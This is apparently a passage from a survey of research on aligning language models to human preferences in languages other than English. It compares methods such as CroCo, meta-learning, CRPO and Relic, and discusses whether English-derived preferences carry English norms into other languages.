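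Tran and colleagues report an average length-controlled win rate of 19.1% after two rounds, compared with 18.2% for implicit cross-lingual rewarding. But the win rates they list for the five languages average 18.5%, and the remaining lead comes entirely from English, since both methods average 17.5% in the other four languages. The two methods are also practically tied on the Instruct model, at 22.1% and 22.0%.

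That is still impressive for a reward that measures only similarity, not which answer is better. It suggests that some of what these methods teach is consistency, so that the model answers in German when it should and says what it would have said in English. Tran and colleagues tested only Spanish, Russian, German and French. The method would probably work less well in Swahili, because low-resource languages are the least likely to share the middle-layer space. The gains may also depend on the starting model, since two methods of this family lowered another model's scores in the CroCo experiments, which the next section covers.

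### English norms in other languages

The most common objection to these methods is that they spread English speakers' norms along with the language. According to *CAPO* (2025), cross-lingual methods often carry over biases from the source language that may not match people's real preferences. *Pak3H* (2026), which presents an Urdu benchmark, adds that studies of transfer measure overall performance and don't check whether a model suits a distinct culture.

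That criticism applies to the results above. The main conversation test uses prompts translated from English, and GPT-4 judges the answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. A Bengali answer that gave advice suited to Ohio could win if it was fluent and followed the instructions. The reported gains show that the models became more helpful by the standards of the English data, but they can't show whether Bengali speakers share those standards.

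The evidence of a problem is better in safety. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that translated English benchmarks miss harms rooted in local culture. In one case it cites, a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe. An English safety dataset is unlikely to mention those products, so a larger Hausa margin on translated English pairs wouldn't necessarily prevent the mistake. The review also describes CultureGuard, a harmful-text filter trained on examples adapted to local cultures. On non-English tests, it beat filters trained on translated English data.

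A stronger version of the objection is that preference training makes a model worse at recognising any other set of preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif tested a small Llama model on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records each annotator's cultural background. The model's average internal representations of preferred and rejected answers were closer together after preference training than before it. They take this as evidence that aligned models are unfit to judge by other people's preferences. If they are right, an English-trained scorer would judge Bengali preferences poorly whatever the language of the prompt. But this evidence is indirect, because a scorer can still separate two groups whose averages are close, and the experiment didn't compare the model's judgements with those of annotators from different cultures.

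*MET* (2026) reports more mixed results for moral reasoning. It trained Qwen3-4B on one of six languages at a time. Training in English lowered the model's English score and training in Chinese lowered its Chinese score, while training in some other languages helped. *MET* suggests that training in a single language can reinforce the biases of its culture, but the transfer between languages doesn't support a cultural explanation. Training in Korean or Hindi, which share a basic word order, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4, despite their shared Confucian heritage.

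*MPO* defends its approach by arguing that safety rules are universal. It cites the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, which apply to users everywhere, and says it does not aim to impose one culture's standards on another. This argument is convincing for a request to build a bomb, which is just as dangerous in Swahili, but less so for insults, religion or medical advice, where the harm depends on local facts. A company can also enforce a rule worldwide without people worldwide agreeing with it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study that found a similar internal direction for refusal across languages, but this only shows that models refuse in a similar way, not what they ought to refuse.

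The other methods' developers largely concede the point for general conversation. Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work, and Tran and colleagues accept that similarity to English may miss meanings that depend on culture. The objection matters more for advice on how to address a mother-in-law, where scoring in English can import many English norms, than for maths, where there are none to import. Guo and colleagues found that native ratings usually beat translated data on cultural questions, which suggests that English preferences are a poor substitute there.

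### Whether English sets a ceiling

The model's English also improves in experiments, which contradicts the simplest form of a second objection, that a model trained to imitate English can never do better than its English. Language-imbalance rewarding raised the English win rate from 24.9% to 34.1%. Training the model only to imitate its translated English answers, without any rejected ones, lowered the rate to 21.9%. The improvement appears to depend on the rejected answers, which show the model what to avoid in English as well.

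Other languages can also outperform English. After MPO, attacks on Llama succeeded in 1.0% of cases in Chinese, 1.9% in Arabic and 2.2% in English, where the rate had been 14.6% before training. The requests are the same in every language, so this comparison is fairer than one between win rates.

Language-imbalance rewarding depends on a gap between English and the other language, though, so its signal weakens as training narrows that gap. In the second round, the win rate fell from 16.9% to 16.0% in German and from 21.8% to 21.2% in Spanish. Scoring under the English prompt doesn't need a gap, but the scorer's mistakes can build up from round to round. In the run with Bengali, Thai and Swahili, the length-controlled win rate in English rose from 17.2% to 22.0% and then dropped to 17.7%. Yang and colleagues suspect that preferences about length had spread from the other languages into English.

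A more lasting limit is that the scorer can't learn preferences that its English data never express. For example, German speakers choose between a formal and a familiar "you", but English has only one form. Pretraining may have taught the model which form is customary, but English judgements don't train it to favour answers that use that form. All four studies used translated English prompts and GPT-4 models as judges, so their results don't show how much such preferences matter.

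## Adding preference data in the target language

Preference data in German could teach a model when to use the formal "you", which English data can't. But native speakers' judgements are expensive, so most experiments instead add translated English preference pairs, or new target-language answers ranked by a reward model or ChatGPT. These experiments can show how much a model gains from training on text in the target language, but not what it would learn from native speakers' preferences.

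### One, five and 23 languages

Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, ran an early comparison on Aya 23 8B, a model that had been pretrained and fine-tuned in 23 languages but not trained on preferences. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and made four mixtures. One was English only, and another had 10,000 prompts in each of English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. The last two covered all 23 languages, one with about 2,200 prompts per language and the other with 10,000.

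The model was trained with DPO and with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning similar to GRPO. In RLOO, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and training compares their rewards. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original on 200 prompts per language. It could declare a tie, so the table shows the trained model's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

| Training prompts | DPO, all 23 languages | DPO, languages not in training | RLOO, all 23 languages | RLOO, languages not in training |
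|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 2.7 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 50,000 in five languages | 4.7 | 3.8 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 9.9 | – | 16.0 | – |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 11.2 | – | 16.4 | – |

With DPO, including the target language in training helped. Judging from the averages, training on five languages produced a lead of about 8 points in those languages, compared with 3.8 in the other 18. Spreading the same number of prompts over all 23 languages doubled the overall lead. With RLOO, the 18 languages left out of training gained at least as much as the five included, and adding the 18 brought no further improvement on these prompts. However, adding them raised the win rate on a separate summarisation test from 65.1% to 70.7%.

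The DPO result has another possible explanation. In each non-English pair, one answer was written directly in the language by the multilingual model Command R+, and the other was written in English by the model Command and then translated by the researchers. The reward model scored the translated answer lower 91% of the time. The non-English pairs therefore mostly taught the model to avoid text that reads like a translation, which English pairs can't teach because neither answer is translated.

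RLOO trains on the model's own answers, scored by the same reward model, rather than on these pairs, so only the language of the prompts changes between mixtures. Five languages were enough in that case, but Aya 23 already performed well in the other 18. A language in which the base model performs very poorly might not benefit in the same way.

### Choosing a pair from 64 answers

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, also used the model's own answers, but with DPO. They translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Their method, CroCo, has four steps:

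1. The model writes 64 answers to each prompt, in the language of the prompt.
2. An English-trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores the answers. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, is multilingual.
3. The answer with the highest score becomes the preferred one. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to μ − 2σ, where μ is the average of the 64 scores and σ is their standard deviation.
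4. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

Suppose the scores average 2 and have a standard deviation of 3, so the target for the rejected answer is −4. If the three lowest scores are −7, −4.5 and −3, the answer that scored −4.5 becomes the rejected one. This rule comes from English-only experiments by Xiao and colleagues (2025), who found it more useful than always rejecting the worst answer.

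CroCo scores each answer under a prompt in the same language, unlike implicit cross-lingual rewarding. Score shifts between languages are harmless when both answers in a pair share a language, but they could matter when CroCo trains on all seven languages together, because a preferred answer in one language can then be paired with a rejected answer in another. The risk seems small, since average scores for EuroLLM-9B, the larger of the two models in the experiment, differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, compared with a spread of about 6 within each language.

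The next table shows how EuroLLM's scores changed on EuroEval, a collection of reading, knowledge and language tests. The answers in the last column come from a different model, aya-3B.

| Test language | English pairs only | Pairs in the test language | Pairs in all seven languages | All seven, answers from aya-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
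| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Preference pairs in the test language beat English pairs in four of the six languages (German, French, Italian and Dutch), although the paper's caption gives five. Their average advantage is about half a point, and it comes entirely from Italian. Without Italian, English pairs average +0.6 and test-language pairs +0.3.

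The Italian result is also doubtful. Italian has only three tests, and most of the gain comes from one of them, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. The score rose almost as much, to 61.3, when Zhang and colleagues deliberately put the prompt in the language of the rejected answer. Since the gain also appears with mismatched prompts, better preferences probably did not cause it. The Spanish loss also comes from a single test. For these well-resourced languages, the table does not clearly show that target-language pairs add anything to English ones.

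Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish weren't part of the seven-language training but still gained 0.2 to 0.5 points from it, about as much as the trained languages did on average. Fine-tuning EuroLLM to imitate translated answers in all seven languages lowered its scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points. CroCo's translated prompts may be clumsy, but the model doesn't learn to copy translated text.

Multiple-choice tests can miss what preference training changes. On open-ended prompts, the seven-language version of EuroLLM beat the original in every language, with length-controlled win rates of 53.8% to 58.4%. The judge was a Qwen model from the same family as the reward model's base, so it may share some of the reward model's biases. A second judge, Magistral, gave win rates of 51.1% to 56.9%. Magistral is less accurate at ranking answers in other languages, which could also explain the lower win rates.

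### Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh

Zhang and colleagues also applied CroCo to EuroLLM separately in four languages with less text. The trained model beat the original in all of them, with the highest win rates in Galician and Welsh, followed by Maltese and Irish. CroCo did better than fine-tuning on translated answers or on the top-scoring answer alone. It also narrowed EuroLLM's deficit against the larger Gemma 3 12B in Galician and Maltese.

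These results show that an English-trained reward model can be useful in Irish, but not that Irish pairs are better than English ones, because the four-language experiment has no English-only run. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure how accurately the reward model ranks answers in these languages. Its accuracy is about 90% in German and French, but the average scores they cite as evidence that it is reliable would be much the same if it ranked Irish answers poorly.

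### Answers from another model

When the answers came from aya-3B, EuroLLM's average gain over all seven languages, including English, fell from 0.4 points to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model learns best from its own answers (on-policy data). But the smaller gain could also have come from aya-3B being a weaker model, or from sampling its answers at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7, which makes the 64 answers more alike. When EuroLLM trained on one language at a time, the source of the answers did not change the average, except for Italian.

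Dang and colleagues' experiments also favour on-policy data, since their DPO training used answers from other models and transferred much less well than RLOO. Zhang and colleagues tested a separate question, whether to generate new answers throughout training. When they did this with DPO in Danish, the score stayed within 0.2 points of the original model's, while a fixed set of answers raised it by about 0.6. They tested only one language and drew 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, so this is weak evidence against the approach.

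The EuroEval results also include models trained with two earlier methods. The model trained with implicit cross-lingual rewarding scored 3.6 to 10.0 points below EuroLLM in English, German, Spanish and French. The model trained with MAPO, which takes its preference signal from translation, scored 2.6 to 7.4 points below. These are separate models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, not retrained versions of EuroLLM, so the gaps may have existed before preference training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the methods, but the results don't show that either method would lower EuroLLM's scores.

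### Preparing a model to learn from 100 pairs

CroCo needs no human labels in the target language. If a few labelled pairs exist, developers can first train the model on other languages and then adapt it with those pairs. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) designed the initial training to make this adaptation effective.

Their method alternates between two steps. The inner step starts from shared weights θ and makes one small update on preference pairs in a language τ:

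θ_τ = θ − α∇L(θ; τ),

where L is the preference loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the size of the step. The outer step measures the loss of the updated weights θ_τ on fresh pairs in the same language. It then changes the shared weights θ to reduce this loss, averaged over several languages. The goal is a starting point from which one update in any of the languages works well. Finally, ordinary DPO or reward-model training adapts the model to the target language.

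To see how this differs from ordinary joint training, suppose a model has a single weight w. The loss is 2w² in one language and ½(w − 1)² in another, so the ideal weights are 0 and 1. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives w = 0.2. After a separate inner step for each language with α = 0.2, the losses are 0.08w² and 0.32(w − 1)², where w is the starting weight. Their sum is lowest at w = 0.8. Starting closer to 1 is better because one step covers 80% of the distance to 0 but only 20% of the distance to 1. After that step, the total loss is 0.06 from this starting point and 0.21 from the joint one.

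Lin and colleagues tested Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters and BLOOM with 7.1 billion. They report win rates up to 33.4% higher than the baselines' with only 100 pairs in the target language. The next table shows the results with more data, as average win rates against the untrained model in French, Catalan and Romanian.

| Model and number of target-language pairs | Target language only | Joint training on other languages first | Meta-learning on other languages first |
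|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, 4,000 pairs | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M, 40,000 pairs | 64.1% | 72.0% | 79.4% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, 8,000 pairs | 61.2% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, 40,000 pairs | 66.9% | 71.5% | 69.0% |

Data in other languages replaced a good deal of target-language data. BLOOM did almost as well with meta-learning on 8,000 pairs as it did without meta-learning on 40,000. The advantage looks even larger on Gemma, but the baseline there may be poorly tuned, since its French win rate fell from 56.2% to 54.0% with ten times as much data. With 40,000 pairs, ordinary joint training overtook meta-learning on BLOOM.

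The choice of training languages mattered little. Before adapting BLOOM to French, Lin and colleagues trained it on one of three groups of four languages: Romance languages; Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi; or Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. After adaptation with 100 French preference pairs, the groups' results overlapped within their margins of error, and the second group had the highest average. None of the groups includes English, and the third consists mostly of languages that the researchers class as low-resource. The results suggest that low-resource languages can be useful sources of preference data, at least alongside Chinese and a little data in the target language. But the only target tested was French, which BLOOM already handles well.

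English may still have shaped the preferences. Dang and colleagues report that the developers of Okapi, one of the two datasets, translated answers back into English and had ChatGPT rank them. Lin and colleagues used reward models trained on the full preference data as judges. Their win rates therefore measure how well a model learned the dataset's preferences, which might differ from those of French or Bengali speakers.

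### When translated pairs do harm

In Swahili and Bengali, training on translated preference pairs can leave a model worse than before. *Language Chain in Alignment* compares three ways of training on the same 3,000 English pairs and their translations. Two of them are standard DPO and CLO, the method from *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, which teaches the model to answer in the language of the prompt. The new method, CRPO, puts four answers to a Swahili prompt in order:

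good Swahili > good English > bad Swahili > bad English.

A good English answer thus ranks above a bad Swahili one, so the model learns about quality as well as language. The four answers form six pairs, and the main part of the loss is

Σ Δᵢⱼ · log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where answer i should rank above answer j, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their implicit rewards. Each term is the Bradley–Terry loss from ordinary DPO, multiplied by a weight Δᵢⱼ. The weight depends on how far apart the two answers belong in the intended order and how far apart the model currently ranks them. A further term trains the model to imitate the good Swahili answer.

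The table shows length-controlled win rates against the same model after fine-tuning but before preference training. A win rate below 50% means that preference training made the model worse.

| Base model and language | DPO | CLO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Swahili | 38.6% | 44.5% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, Swahili | 46.2% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Swahili | 28.0% | 35.2% | 50.8% |
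| Llama 2 7B, Bengali | 34.9% | 33.2% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bengali | 34.8% | 35.7% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B, Bengali | 24.6% | 20.0% | 48.7% |
| Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, average of all three models | 57.5% | 53.5% | 64.7% |

DPO and CLO made the models worse in all six Swahili and Bengali cases, although both helped on average in the better-resourced languages. CRPO clearly improved only Llama 3, leaving Mistral about the same and making Llama 2 worse. The base model determined whether target-language pairs helped at all, and the size of the effect depended on the training method.

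The researchers attribute the damage to unstable training when the model knows too little of the language. They think the English answers give CRPO a more reliable guide to quality. When they gave all six pairs equal weight, results dropped notably and the model tended to answer in English, so the weighting matters. But some of CRPO's advantage over standard DPO may come from the imitation term.

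CLO did far better in its developers' own experiments. It beat the fine-tuned model in Swahili with all five base models (win rates of 51.3% to 83.0%) and in Yoruba (51.1% to 68.9%). The 83.0% was for Llama 3, which scored only 43.8% with CLO in the later comparison. The original experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter translation model and GPT-4o as judge, while the later comparison used different data and GPT-5 for both translation and judging.

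The fine-tuned models used as CLO's baseline may also explain the difference. In the original experiment, they tended to answer in English when they had little training in the target language. CLO is designed to correct this, so it helps much less if the fine-tuned model already answers in Swahili. CLO's default setting, which updates only the attention layers, may also limit its performance. In Swahili, updating all of Llama 2's weights produced a model that won 70% of comparisons with the default version.

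### Unlabelled text in the target language

Developers may not need preference labels in the target language if they have enough ordinary questions and answers. Wu and Choudhury used such text to bring a reward model's representations of English and another language closer together. They also compared this method with reward models trained on target-language labels. The comparison uses average accuracies for Korean, Thai and Chinese on three Reddit forums, and it shows how much those labels help.

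| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English labels | 62.1% |
| English labels and unlabelled text in the target language | 66.1% |
| Labels in the target language | 65.9% |
| Labels in both languages | 67.9% |

Adding the unlabelled text improved results as much as replacing the English labels with target-language ones. Using labels in both languages was still better by nearly two points. In one test on Korean legal questions, with the total amount of data fixed, the best mix was about 40% unlabelled Korean and 60% labelled English.

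This is a favourable case, because the target-language text was a machine translation of posts from the same forums. Real Korean posts would also differ from English ones in topic and style, so making the two sets look alike could remove differences that matter. The method also uses no direct information about which Korean answers are good. Wu and Choudhury warn that the model could match the two sets of representations without transferring the intended preference. They recommend more varied target-language data to make this less likely.

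### Showing the reward model examples

*Relic* tests four Indian languages in which existing reward models perform close to chance: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. In one case, a reward model compared two answers to a request for help with hotwiring cars. It ranked the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it ranked the unsafe answer higher, scoring it −2.45 against −3.64 for the safe one.

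Relic does not change the reward model's weights. Before the model scores a Bodo answer, a search program called a retriever adds examples of good and bad answers in related languages with more text, such as Hindi. To train the retriever, the researchers take a Bodo answer already labelled good or bad and find the 25 most similar good answers and the 25 most similar bad answers in Hindi, which gives 625 possible pairs. The reward model scores the Bodo answer with each pair in its prompt. The most useful pair is the one that most raises the score of a good answer or most lowers the score of a bad one. The retriever learns to find such pairs for new answers.

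The researchers translated three English preference datasets into the four languages and checked the translations by hand. The table gives pairwise accuracy, averaged over the three datasets and two reward models. The middle column shows results for an earlier retriever trained to find relevant examples but not to contrast good and bad ones.

| Language | No examples | Relevant examples | Relic |
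|---|---|---|---|
| Odia | 54.9% | 61.0% | 68.7% |
| Santali | 52.0% | 53.9% | 64.9% |
| Bodo | 52.6% | 57.1% | 63.5% |
| Manipuri | 51.2% | 54.7% | 62.8% |

Relic raised accuracy by 14 points on safety pairs and by 11 to 12 points on the other two datasets. Both parts of the method helped. On the safety pairs, with the larger reward model, the earlier retriever reached 57.8% using examples in the target language alone. Adding examples in related languages raised accuracy to 64.1%, and then adding the contrast between good and bad answers raised it to 68.1%.

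Relic still needs labels in the target language, but each label can apply to a single answer, so annotators don't have to write or find a second answer to the same question. Developers can also reuse any dataset that marks answers as good or bad.

### What each method needs

The methods suit different situations, since each depends on something that a low-resource language may lack.

| Method | Needed in the target language | Needed in other languages | Gap that remains |
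|---|---|---|---|
| CroCo | Translated prompts, and a model that can answer them | A reward model that ranks target-language answers well | Still behind Gemma 3 12B in all seven main languages |
| Meta-learning | About 100 ranked pairs | Ranked pairs in several languages | No test with native speakers' judgements |
| CRPO | About 3,000 translated pairs | The English originals | No gain in Bengali for two of three base models |
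| Wu and Choudhury's reward model | Unlabelled questions and answers | English preference pairs | Nearly two points below labels in both languages |
| Relic | Answers labelled good or bad | Labelled answers in related languages | About 35% of pairs still ranked wrongly |

The methods also differ in when they need extra compute. CroCo generates 1.28 million answers per language before training starts, but the finished model takes no more compute to run than the original. Relic avoids retraining the reward model, but it lengthens the prompt every time the model scores an answer. This is a particular problem in languages whose words take many tokens, and the researchers had to cut examples that didn't fit.

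CroCo would probably fail in Bodo on its own. The larger reward model in *Relic*, an earlier Skywork model, ranked only 52% of Bodo pairs correctly without examples, so using it to choose the best of 64 answers would be little better than choosing at random. Relic raised the model's accuracy to 62%, so it could improve the scores that CroCo uses to choose its pairs. The model generating the answers would still need to be able to write at least one good answer in Bodo.
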